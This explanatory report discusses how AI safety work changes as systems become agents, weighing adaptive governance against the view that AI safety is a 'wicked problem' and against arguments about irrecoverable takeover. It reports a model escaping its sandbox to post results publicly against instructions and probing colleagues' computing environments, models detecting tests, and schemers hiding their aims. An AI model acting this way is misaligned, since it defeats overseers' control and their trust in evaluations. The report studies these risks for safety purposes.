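# Managing AI safety as capabilities grow: adaptive governance, public participation and the case against relying on them

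## Why the safety problem changes as AI systems become more capable

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. AI safety is the effort to keep such systems from doing serious harm. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, is only one part of that effort, because a system that does what its users intend will also help users who intend to commit fraud. Safety also depends on security, oversight, law and how well the rest of society can cope with mistakes.

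AI systems have changed quickly since 2023, and so have their dangers. A safeguard that suits a program for answering questions may do little about one that works overnight on a company's servers. One response is to treat safety as ongoing work, which means monitoring the systems, consulting the people they affect and revising the rules repeatedly. Whether anyone should rely on this approach is disputed, and much of the dispute is about how the problem changes and how fast.

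### From chat programs to agents

In late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that could neither look at a photo nor look anything up on the internet, as Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.) It could do harm only through the text it produced. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists scams, fraud, blackmail and extortion among the criminal uses of generated content. Because chatbots were general-purpose, developers could no longer rely on testing software for a single job. A tester can try a tax program on tax returns, but a chat program takes any request from any line of work. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that this breadth complicates evaluation,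 oversight and the assignment of responsibility. Developers still had one strong safeguard that took little design, since a person had to put the text to use and could read it first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a company essay of June 2026, describes, for example, people copying short snippets of code out of a chatbot and into a text editor.

That safeguard weakened once the tools began to write whole files and then to run the code themselves. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic reports, Claude wrote more than 80%, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. But the number of lines matters for safety because somebody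 has to read them. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, but those bugs came from code that Anthropic credits to its own engineers, so the estimate doesn't show how well Claude catches mistakes made by another Claude, which may share its blind spots.

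The same skill brought a new danger from outside. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* is a press summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the summary, AI systems can write harmful code and find software flaws that criminals can exploit, and one AI agent finished ahead of at least 95% of the teams in a big cybersecurity contest in 2025. A year later, according to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems in the first weeks of one programme, so defenders now struggle to patch flaws as fast as they can find them.

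By 2026 the leading systems had become agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without waiting for a person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how long a task would take a person if a system can complete it about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

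OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure during limited internal use of a model the company had trained to work for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal channel. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model did so after spending about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up.

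OpenAI's controls fell short here because, like those on most AI assistants, they judged actions one at a time, and a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The tests OpenAI ran before deployment had also missed the behaviour because they were designed for shorter tasks. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert review, models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities more likely to go undetected.

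Agents also help build the next generation of AI. Anthropic says the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. Developers may also have less time to check each model, since, as Rodriguez points out, faster generations leave less time before the new model starts work on the next. Most of this has not happened yet. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes humans as still central to the work.

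### How fast the change is going

The best current measure of the pace of AI progress comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly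 twice as fast with help from AI*.

The estimate warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

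Benchmarks in general may also be a poor guide to how agents perform in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's task lengths with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds that agents there manage much shorter tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports the trend but also finds the task lengths uncertain. Varying the treatment of human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

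Progress looks very fast on tasks with a checkable answer and slower on messy everyday work, though nobody has established how much slower. The slower progress is only partly reassuring, because breaking into a computer system is a task with a checkable answer.

### Solved problems and managed problems

In this report, a problem is *solved* if a method for handling it keeps working, without revision, as systems become more capable. A problem is *managed* if it is never solved but continued monitoring and correction keep it within tolerable bounds.

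Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a solution in this sense, because it needs no upkeep and finding larger primes doesn't weaken it. Clean drinking water depends on continuing work. A city can go a century without cholera because people test and treat the water and repair the pipes, but the disease can return if they stop. Needing this work doesn't make the waterworks a failure. Similarly, a training method that makes today's models behave well but must be redesigned for the next generation is a form of management, however good its results.

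Researchers in the field treat AI safety both as a problem to solve and as one to keep managing. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers research on the prospects of the alignment problem "being solved" and research on future-proofing the rules. Part of a problem that needs ongoing management may still be solved, as smallpox was within public health. Whether AI safety as a whole could ever be solved is a separate argument, which draws on the idea of "wicked problems" that have no definitive formulation and no point at which they are finished.

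Managing risk never removes all of it. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards and that someone has decided to accept. A danger that nobody has noticed also remains after safeguards, but it is not residual risk, because nobody has decided to accept it. An official who calls it residual wrongly implies that someone judged it acceptable.

### The cycle of adaptive governance

Adaptive governance is rule-making with planned revisions. Those in charge monitor what happens, evaluate it, adjust the rules or safeguards, and repeat. The case for it starts from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may lock in the wrong measures, while waiting for full evidence leaves people exposed. Xavier proposes that institutions act on the best evidence they have, state their uncertainties, and review their arrangements every three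 or six months in light of incidents, near misses and new models. Certain abilities or patterns of misuse would automatically trigger tighter access or a suspension, without waiting for a review. Xavier built this framework from existing reports and scholarship and has not tested it.

OpenAI's handling of its long-running model shows one cycle of this process. OpenAI found the unwanted behaviour by monitoring the model during limited use, then paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can halt it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It restored limited access, continued to tune the system, and several weeks later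 had seen no serious circumvention.

The misses are residual risk because OpenAI knew of them and went ahead. In one, the model tried without good reason to enter computing environments that belonged to other employees. OpenAI itself ran the replay, graded the results and decided to go ahead, and an outsider might have graded the model's attempt more harshly.

### Four conditions for management to work

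A cycle like this can succeed only if the four conditions below hold. These are this report's own criteria, not a standard the field has agreed on. Each is included because of what happens when it alone is missing.

**Timely detection.** Danger has to be detected before it has done its worst. Even quick and willing regulators can't respond to harm they don't see, and harms that are repairable one by one can accumulate until together they may be past repair. Models that behave differently when tested directly threaten timely detection. Measurement problems threaten it too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to building AI are getting harder to measure as they grow.

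The response lag is the time from a change in capability or risk to a working change in the safeguards or rules. If the lag is too long, each remedy suits the previous generation of systems, even when everyone can see the danger. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, systems can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long after a three-month review period, and about 2.8 times as long after six months. After the review, someone must still draft the change, test it and put it into effect.

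**Survivable errors.** Learning from mistakes requires that somebody is in a position to learn afterwards. Without this condition, it makes no difference if observers spot the failure at once and the right people act within the hour. The GitHub episode is a mild example of an act that no one could take back. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This error was easily survivable because the submission contained only a faster way to train a small language model. If the model had published something dangerous, closing the submission quickly would have been no more effective.

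**Lasting ability and will to correct.** People may see a danger in time and know the remedy, yet fail to act because they have lost the ability or the will. They can lose the ability when the work moves too fast for them to supervise. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's essay, describes days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. Competition can weaken the will. A developer that continues while its rivals pause could take the lead, and the essay calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". Anthropic says in the essay that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, so its willingness to correct course depends on theirs.

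## The argument that AI safety has no final solution

Some researchers think that AI safety will never be a solved problem, however good its methods become. Their argument starts from a theory of town planning in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973). Rittel and Webber argued that the search for a science of social policy was bound to fail because science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, which have a clear statement and an answer that other experts can check. Planners face "wicked" problems, in the sense of stubborn, which have neither.

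Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives everyday examples of puzzles, problems and wicked problems in *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, part of his textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Drawing up a school timetable is a puzzle because the planner has all the information at the start. A refrigerator that doesn't cool is a problem. Somebody has to find the faulty part, but can then probably fix it. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem, with many causes and no remedy that is simply correct. When one university campus banned single-use water bottles, people who had forgotten their reusable ones bought more sugary bottled drinks.

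### How well AI safety fits the description

*The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) applies all ten of Rittel and Webber's features of wicked problems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task. Five of the features concern whether safety work could ever end, and some fit AI safety better than others.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and the way people describe it shapes the remedies they look for. Doker notes that those who see AGI as an engineering matter will look for better computation, while those who see it as an ethical matter will try to align its behaviour with human values. AI safety as a whole seems to fit this description, since a bank that fears fraud and a laboratory that fears misaligned successors are working on different problems that are both called AI safety. But much of Doker's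 evidence concerns the meaning of "intelligence", which matters most to a lawyer deciding which systems a statute covers. It matters less to an engineer, who can check whether a program has left its sandbox without deciding whether the program is intelligent.

Wicked problems also lack a stopping rule, a point at which the work is complete. Doker argues that AGI would have no natural end-point, since people might keep improving it or it might keep improving itself. This does not show that safety work would have no end-point, because it could end while development continued if a safeguard worked on systems of any ability.

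People judge answers to a wicked problem as better or worse according to their interests and values, and there is no neutral test of whether an answer is true. This description fits the question of how freely a chatbot should give medical advice. It fits less well when nearly everyone agrees on the outcome to avoid, such as an attack on a hospital's computers.

The feature that best fits AI safety is the lack of any immediate or final test of a remedy. A remedy's effects keep appearing over time, so one that works today may fail later. In Doker's example, an AGI that runs a health service raises efficiency at first, then begins to ration care by patients' genes or economic value. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, a difficulty that town planners never had.

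Finally, every attempt at a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation" that nobody can undo. Doker and Hendrycks cite this feature, yet Doker recommends iterative governance and Hendrycks expects that making AI safe will take trial and error. Trial and error works only if most mistakes can be repaired. AI safety has this feature in part. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. How much weight to give irreversible errors is a separate argument.

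So AI safety is wicked in some respects and tame in others. Even if the problem as a whole is wicked, some of its tame parts may have lasting solutions.

### From wicked problems to a problem without end

In the *Conclusion* to the same chapter, Hendrycks writes that AI safety is not a mathematical puzzle to be solved once and for all, and that it will probably require continuing, coordinated effort and flexible strategies. His main reason is that complex systems can acquire new properties as they grow, so a safe small system may not stay safe when developers enlarge it. He adds that enlarging a working system is still more promising than building a large one from scratch.

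People also adapt to rules. Hendrycks recounts that around 1900 Argentina taxed bachelors but exempted any man who could prove that a woman had turned him down. Without anyone organising it, bachelors began paying women to say they had refused them. People subject to AI rules have at least as much to gain from a loophole, and AI systems may also be able to search for one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and his co-authors, applies the idea more narrowly. It accepts that researchers have made progress in controlling single AI systems, but it calls steering a whole population of systems through rapid, fully automated AI research a wicked problem. Each attempt at a solution would change the problem, and nobody could fully test a remedy before using it. The paper does not conclude that continuing management would be enough. It says that capabilities could outrun the safeguards,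 and that preventing this would take human inspection thorough enough to slow the process greatly.

Other writers go further and call the idea of "solving" AI safety a category mistake: it treats safety as a kind of thing it isn't, like asking when a city will finish its policing. *Non-termination*, an essay posted online, argues this from the behaviour of systems in general. In its account, law, science and economies never reach a final state but keep branching and adapting, and AI speeds this up while changing the conditions people react to. Safeguards therefore decay, as approval becomes a formality and people come to see decisions the way the AI system frames them.

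According to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026), where he is a fellow, Jeffrey Snover argues that talk of "AI safety" makes a different category mistake by treating AI as a system when it is only a component of one. This is a useful correction, but it doesn't imply that the work is endless, because engineers often finish building safe machines from parts that sometimes fail.

Put together, the conceptual case runs like this:

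1. AI systems keep changing, and so do the people and institutions that use them.
2. These changes keep producing dangers that earlier safeguards don't cover, partly because people and AI systems adapt to the safeguards.
3. No test can show in advance that a safeguard will cope with every later change.
4. People disagree about how AI systems ought to behave, and they change their minds.
5. Therefore no set of safeguards will keep the risk tolerable for good without revision.

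The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow, because change doesn't defeat every safeguard. *Non-termination* cites mathematics as a field that never ends, but the field contains finished results, such as Euclid's proof about the primes, which survived when mathematicians rebuilt the foundations of their subject. And if no test is conclusive, nobody could be sure a safeguard was final, but that doesn't show that none is.

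For practical purposes the weaker result may be enough. A developer who can't tell whether a safeguard will hold for the next model has to keep checking it and be ready to replace it. Even a mathematical proof about a model wouldn't remove this need, since it would cover only the property somebody had thought to write down. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a major share of the harm is likely to emerge from interactions between many people and machines, so verifying a property of one model can't rule out that harm. Suppose a thousand trading programs each sell when prices fall, as their owners intended, and together they crash the market. Großmann also claims that alignment is unsolvable wherever it can be defined precisely, but the point about interactions doesn't depend on that claim, because the programs in the trading example are aligned.

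The historical record can't yet settle whether AI safety has a final solution. *Non-termination* acknowledges that its thesis would be weaker if alignment methods lasted without continual adaptation. Nobody has such methods for frontier AI. But researchers would probably also keep revising their methods if a lasting solution existed and they hadn't found it.

### Values that differ and change

The premise about values would hold even if AI stopped improving. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that the usual definition of alignment leaves open which values, or whose, AI should be aligned with. LaCroix borrows a framework from economics in which a principal relies on an agent to act on its behalf. An AI system in a hospital might have the doctor, the patient, the insurer and the developer as principals, all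 wanting different things. Engineers can't remove that conflict by making the system more obedient, because someone still has to decide whom it obeys.

Doker cites the Moral Machine experiment as evidence that the disagreement is real. MIT researchers asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do in various moral dilemmas. The preference for saving younger people over older ones varied greatly by region, though participants across cultures agreed on putting human lives before those of animals. Values also change over time. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries and now condemn it, so an AI system built to serve their settled values at the time would have helped to preserve slavery.

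This is a strong argument against fixing a target once, but a weaker one against any solution at all, because a solution need not have a fixed target. Developers might build a system that follows people's intentions as they change, or one that reliably accepts correction, which researchers call corrigibility. If either kind of system kept working at every level of ability, alignment would be solved in the sense this report uses, although people would still argue about what to ask of the system.

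An AI system that follows prevailing values would have served slaveholders in their day. Openness to correction makes moral progress possible, but people still have to make that progress, and those in power may not want to. An influential system will also affect the values it is supposed to follow. If millions of people take advice from one system and their opinions drift towards its own, the system can match their opinions perfectly without having served them well. Developers would need a way to distinguish changes of mind that people would stand by from those the system had produced. That is harder than following instructions, and it can't be left to the system alone. Public consultation can inform these choices, but it doesn't determine whose answer should prevail.

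### Casper's case for institutions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He expects it to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did. Even in the 1940s, when nuclear weapons might have made a form of global control possible, no country came to dominate the world. Once advanced AI has spread, some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and a well-aligned system will work as well for them as for anyone else. Alignment would therefore ensure safety only if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if the combined effects of many systems did not cause a catastrophe. Casper considers both conditions highly uncertain.

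Casper mainly compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have nearly solved what he calls the technical "nuclear alignment" problem, since reactors reliably produce power and bombs reliably destroy cities when the people who control them want that, but the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. Casper adds that better alignment could even raise the risk from AI by speeding up development and making misuse more effective. He also thinks it is convenient for AI companies to locate the danger in the technology rather than in themselves, because their proposed remedy would make them rich and powerful. He argues that the field should put its main effort into government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

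The nuclear comparison is good evidence that technical control is not sufficient for safety, but poor evidence that it is a minor matter, because engineers already had control of the weapons. If warheads sometimes launched themselves, a treaty between their owners would do little to make people safer. One commenter objected that Casper had left out the danger the field began with, an AI system whose own goals are incompatible with human survival. Bombs have no goals, so we can't use the comparison to judge how serious that danger is.

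The discussion so far has mixed a weak claim, that technical solutions are necessary but never final, with a strong one, that technical alignment is not the main need. Hendrycks's textbook supports the weak claim, and Casper's essay defends the strong one. The strong claim doesn't follow from the weak one. Farmers never finish growing food, for example, but that doesn't make food any less necessary. Casper therefore needs another premise about how good alignment already is. When readers pressed him, he said he thought it more likely than not that researchers are already good enough at alignment for safety.

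### Objections and replies

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, disputed the strong claim in the comments on Casper's essay. He agrees that any catastrophe would probably come from people who weren't following best practice, but institutions can't enforce a safe practice that nobody has invented. Byrnes compares AI research with the handling of dangerous viruses, where biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, the strictest. He writes that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studies potential pandemic viruses at level 2, which he considers inadequate, and asks whether this made it a waste of time to invent level 4. He wants some people to develop strict methods and make them cheap and easy to use, others to press laboratories to adopt them, and a third group to argue against doing such research at present. He thinks humanity must either never build AI far beyond human ability, or both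 devise adequate practices for it and get the relevant people to follow them. He expects every part of this to be very hard.

Casper replied that he had never meant that alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He was addressing frontier companies and their allies, who he thinks focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies. That is easier to defend than the strong claim because it concerns how to divide effort. Byrnes has the stronger argument on the central point. A regulator can order a company to use a known method of containment, but nobody yet knows what the equivalent of a level 4 laboratory would be for a system that outwits its overseers.

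Byrnes also complained that the essay reads as if technical and institutional work compete, when they plainly needn't. The worry is that talk of endless management will draw people and money away from technical research. Casper worried instead that alignment has already crowded out work on institutions, and said that large parts of the AI safety community behave as if alignment were enough. Byrnes answered that leading figures and organisations in the field reject that belief, and that many of them put much of their effort into governance. Another commenter reported doing technical work because it suited their skills, while giving almost all their donations to governance.

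These are impressions, and Byrnes admitted that he didn't know how the main funder divided its money. Neither side showed that one kind of work had displaced the other. The two compete to some extent for researchers' time, but management also creates demand for technical work. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions, for example, is a management tool that took technical work to invent.

Another commenter objected to the word "neverending", arguing that the dangerous period will last a few decades at most. By then, the commenter expects, systems far more capable than people will have changed the institutions themselves, and greater intelligence will solve most of today's coordination problems. Humanity will meanwhile hand over control to some kind of successor, and whether that successor shares human preferences is in large part a technical question. Casper replied that this view seemed to rest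 on normal institutions losing control to a small regime, which he thinks unlikely, and that such a view can easily justify harmful acts. The commenter denied making that assumption and claimed only that being smarter solves most coordination problems, and can do so honestly.

Whether that is true depends on why wicked problems are hard. Peter Levine raised the question in *can AI solve “wicked problems”?* while teaching Rittel and Webber's article to public policy students. Greater intelligence would help where people lack information or can't find a bargain that suits everybody, but it would help less where they want incompatible things, because there may be no such bargain. The objection still applies to plans meant to last forever. Thirty years would cover many generations of frontier models, and safeguards would need revision throughout. But if a handover of control is due at the end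 of that period, certain technical work has to be finished by then, and a programme that plans only for further rounds of review would not be ready.

One could object that a management system that worked well enough would itself be a solution. *Non-termination* replies that the problem would still never enter a solved state and that calling the upkeep a "fix" invites complacency. The dispute is partly about words. Under this report's definition of a solved problem, the lasting method could be a procedure for revising other safeguards. If one procedure of monitoring and correction worked for every future generation of AI, the problem would count as solved at that level, even if the individual safeguards kept changing. AI systems might do the upkeep themselves. No one has shown that such a procedure exists. It would have to satisfy the four conditions for every future generation, including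 generations whose work people can't follow.

The label "managed" could also do harm by lowering ambition. An official who believes that no solution is possible may settle for whatever risk remains after a modest effort. Calling the problem "solved" carries a similar danger, since people tend to stop looking at problems they think are solved. Management can still have a demanding standard. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, has argued that companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level that people accept from nuclear reactors. Reactors need management for as long as they run, and people still expect meltdowns to be rare.

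### The 2026 dispute over how close alignment is

Casper's premise that alignment is already good enough has found some recent support. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. Garriga-Alonso's case is relevant to the worry about displacement because he left thinking the technical work was nearly done, not because anyone had persuaded him that institutions mattered more.

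Optimists give several reasons for their view. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values, because the dominant training method was trial and error in simulated worlds. Developers now start by training models on vast amounts of human writing, from which the models learn a good deal about human values. Progress has also come in small steps, which lets researchers fix problems between models. Researchers can study misalignment safely by deliberately producing it in test models, called "model organisms" after the species, such as fruit flies, that biologists use in experiments. They can also use weaker but trusted AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, which is called scalable oversight. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic versions of this had worked better than he expected.

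Most of the other researchers in the article think the hardest part is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt expects many methods to fail once models are far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the danger grows when systems pass that threshold, because they have many more ways to deceive people and hide what they do. He puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

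All these figures are personal judgements, and no accepted method exists for calculating them, so the reasons behind them are more informative. Garriga-Alonso writes that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail at it many times, still be fine, and learn from their mistakes. This is confidence that developers can manage the problem by correcting errors in time, and it gives no grounds for thinking that present methods would keep working without revision. Leike also welcomes the chance to improve safeguards model by model, but he disagrees with Garriga-Alonso about whether this will keep working when the models are more capable than the people who correct them.

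The answer may also depend on effort. Greenblatt estimates that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. Both think institutions are needed to get the technical work done, which is a reason to support institutions even if alignment is a major problem.

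## The argument that some errors cannot be corrected afterwards

Garriga-Alonso is optimistic because AI developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. But people learn from a failure only if they survive it, and some failures of advanced AI might leave nobody able to learn from them. This is the most serious objection to relying on management, and it predates today's AI systems.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be global and horrible, but he classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

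People learned to handle poisonous foods, car crashes and epidemics by trial and error, because these happened many times and most people survived. Nobody has that kind of experience with existential disasters. Bostrom concludes that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is unworkable for such risks. He argues that people must foresee new threats and accept the moral and economic sacrifices needed to prevent them. He also doubts that institutions shaped by ordinary disasters will take unprecedented ones seriously enough.

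His claim covers only the terminal outcome. People can still learn from theory, or from smaller accidents with the same technology. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could safely test this, but physicists knew enough to work out beforehand that it was very unlikely. With AI, much depends on whether theory or smaller accidents can be similarly informative.

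### The first-attempt argument

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that at present neither can. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and in 2022 announced that its new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

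Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people's attempts to change its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, explains why the change is so dangerous. The argument has three premises:

1. Before and After differ sharply, because only in the After period does an AI have a real option of taking over.
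2. Methods that worked Before are liable to fail After, and nobody can test them in those conditions in advance.
3. If they fail, there is no second attempt.

If all three are true, developers must get alignment right the first time, in conditions they have never been able to try.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a co-worker called Bob, who is a candidate for dictator of the country. You first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses power. Bob behaves well, but this is poor evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople were watching and could still have beaten him up or denied him the real job.

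Developers could try to trick a weak AI into believing that it had a chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less perceptive than the one they are worried about. They could study what goes on inside the AI, but applying those findings to a much more capable successor would require an untested theory of how AI minds change as they grow. A scheme in which several superintelligences police one another would also have to work the first time.

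A long record of success may not help either. If aliens had offered Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, and destruction for failing, physicists relying on Newton's laws would have had many successful predictions behind them. They would still have failed, because those laws break down close to the speed of light. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, and few regulators would have dared to refuse permission because of those.

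The Newton story shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have a solid understanding of their work. They are confident that AI developers would fail because they judge that the field has no such understanding. They conclude that nobody should rush to push AI as far as it will go, and that no government should allow it.

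### How small risks add up

Even if a fatal error is unlikely on any one occasion, the total risk depends on how many occasions there are. As an illustration, if each new generation of frontier AI had a 1% chance of causing a failure from which nobody could recover, the chance of getting through 20 generations safely would be 0.99^20, or about 82%. The total risk would therefore be about 18%.

Now suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation. The total risk is then at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which stays below 2% however many generations follow.

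| Risk of irrecoverable failure | Total after 20 generations | Total if generations never end |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 18% | Approaches 100% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each time | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Starts at 1%, halves each time | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If the risk doubled each time instead, the cumulative risk would pass 50% in the sixth generation. In general, if the risk in generation *k* is *r*ₖ, the chance of surviving *n* generations is (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ). If no single generation is certain to be fatal, that chance stays above some positive level forever only if the risks have a finite sum.

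Management is therefore sufficient only if it lowers the risk fast enough from one generation to the next. A safety team may do very good work to keep each generation's risk steady as systems become more capable, but the total risk still rises with each generation. If every generation carried the same risk, developers would have to hold it to about 0.1% to keep the total over 20 generations to 2%.

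These results depend on several assumptions. Nobody has measured the 1%, which has to be the chance that a generation fails given that all the earlier ones went well. If there were instead a 1% chance of a single flaw running through every generation, and that flaw would prove fatal in the first generation or never, the total risk would be 1%, not 18%. The total also depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, so slowing development helps only if developers build fewer generations or use the time to make each one safer. Finally, the calculation treats every generation as either fatal or harmless, so it leaves out damage that makes people less able to cope with the next one.

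Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the risk of extinction from an AI takeover is close to zero until AI becomes able to take over, and then jumps, rather than staying at a steady 1%. A record without disasters can't rule this out, and it can't even distinguish well between small steady risks. Developers who face a 1% risk with each generation have an 82% chance of getting through 20 generations without disaster, while those who face a 0.1% risk have a 98% chance. Better evidence would have to come from smaller failures, if any happen before a fatal one.

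### Whether warnings will come first

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment, expects plenty of chances to correct errors. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he denies that there will be a distinct point after which correction becomes impossible. He argues that AI capabilities have grown continuously, though exponentially, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. People who use AI also become more capable, including at defence and at research on controlling AI.

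Barak pictures many generations of Bobs instead of one Bob who goes from mock ruler to dictator. They start as interns, then manage other Bobs, and perhaps one becomes the real mayor of a town. Disaster would come without warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks this is very unlikely and expects increasingly large failures long before one that could kill everyone. He concedes that people might explain these failures away, in which case humanity would have had many chances and missed them all.

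Commenters on the post disagreed about how much continuity helps. One argued that even if failures progress gradually from ones people can study to ones that kill the observer, methods must still work once failures are fatal. Another replied that new conditions may not differ in ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Both are right, so the first-attempt argument identifies an untested step but doesn't establish how likely it is to go wrong.

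A more specific objection concerns AI systems that scheme, hiding their aims in order to act on them later. Suppose systems above some level of ability can reliably hide, but taking over requires a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only the schemers too weak to hide, and would need methods that keep working up to the higher level. Barak finds it implausible that one generation of systems would wait for a later one to act. He adds that researchers need to study whether AI systems might feel an affinity with one another or communicate in secret.

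His case is strongest for faults that AI systems don't try to conceal. For example, OpenAI changed its safeguards after the model escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub. His case is weaker where systems might deliberately conceal their faults, because a lack of visible failures could mean either that the systems are safe or that they have become good at hiding.

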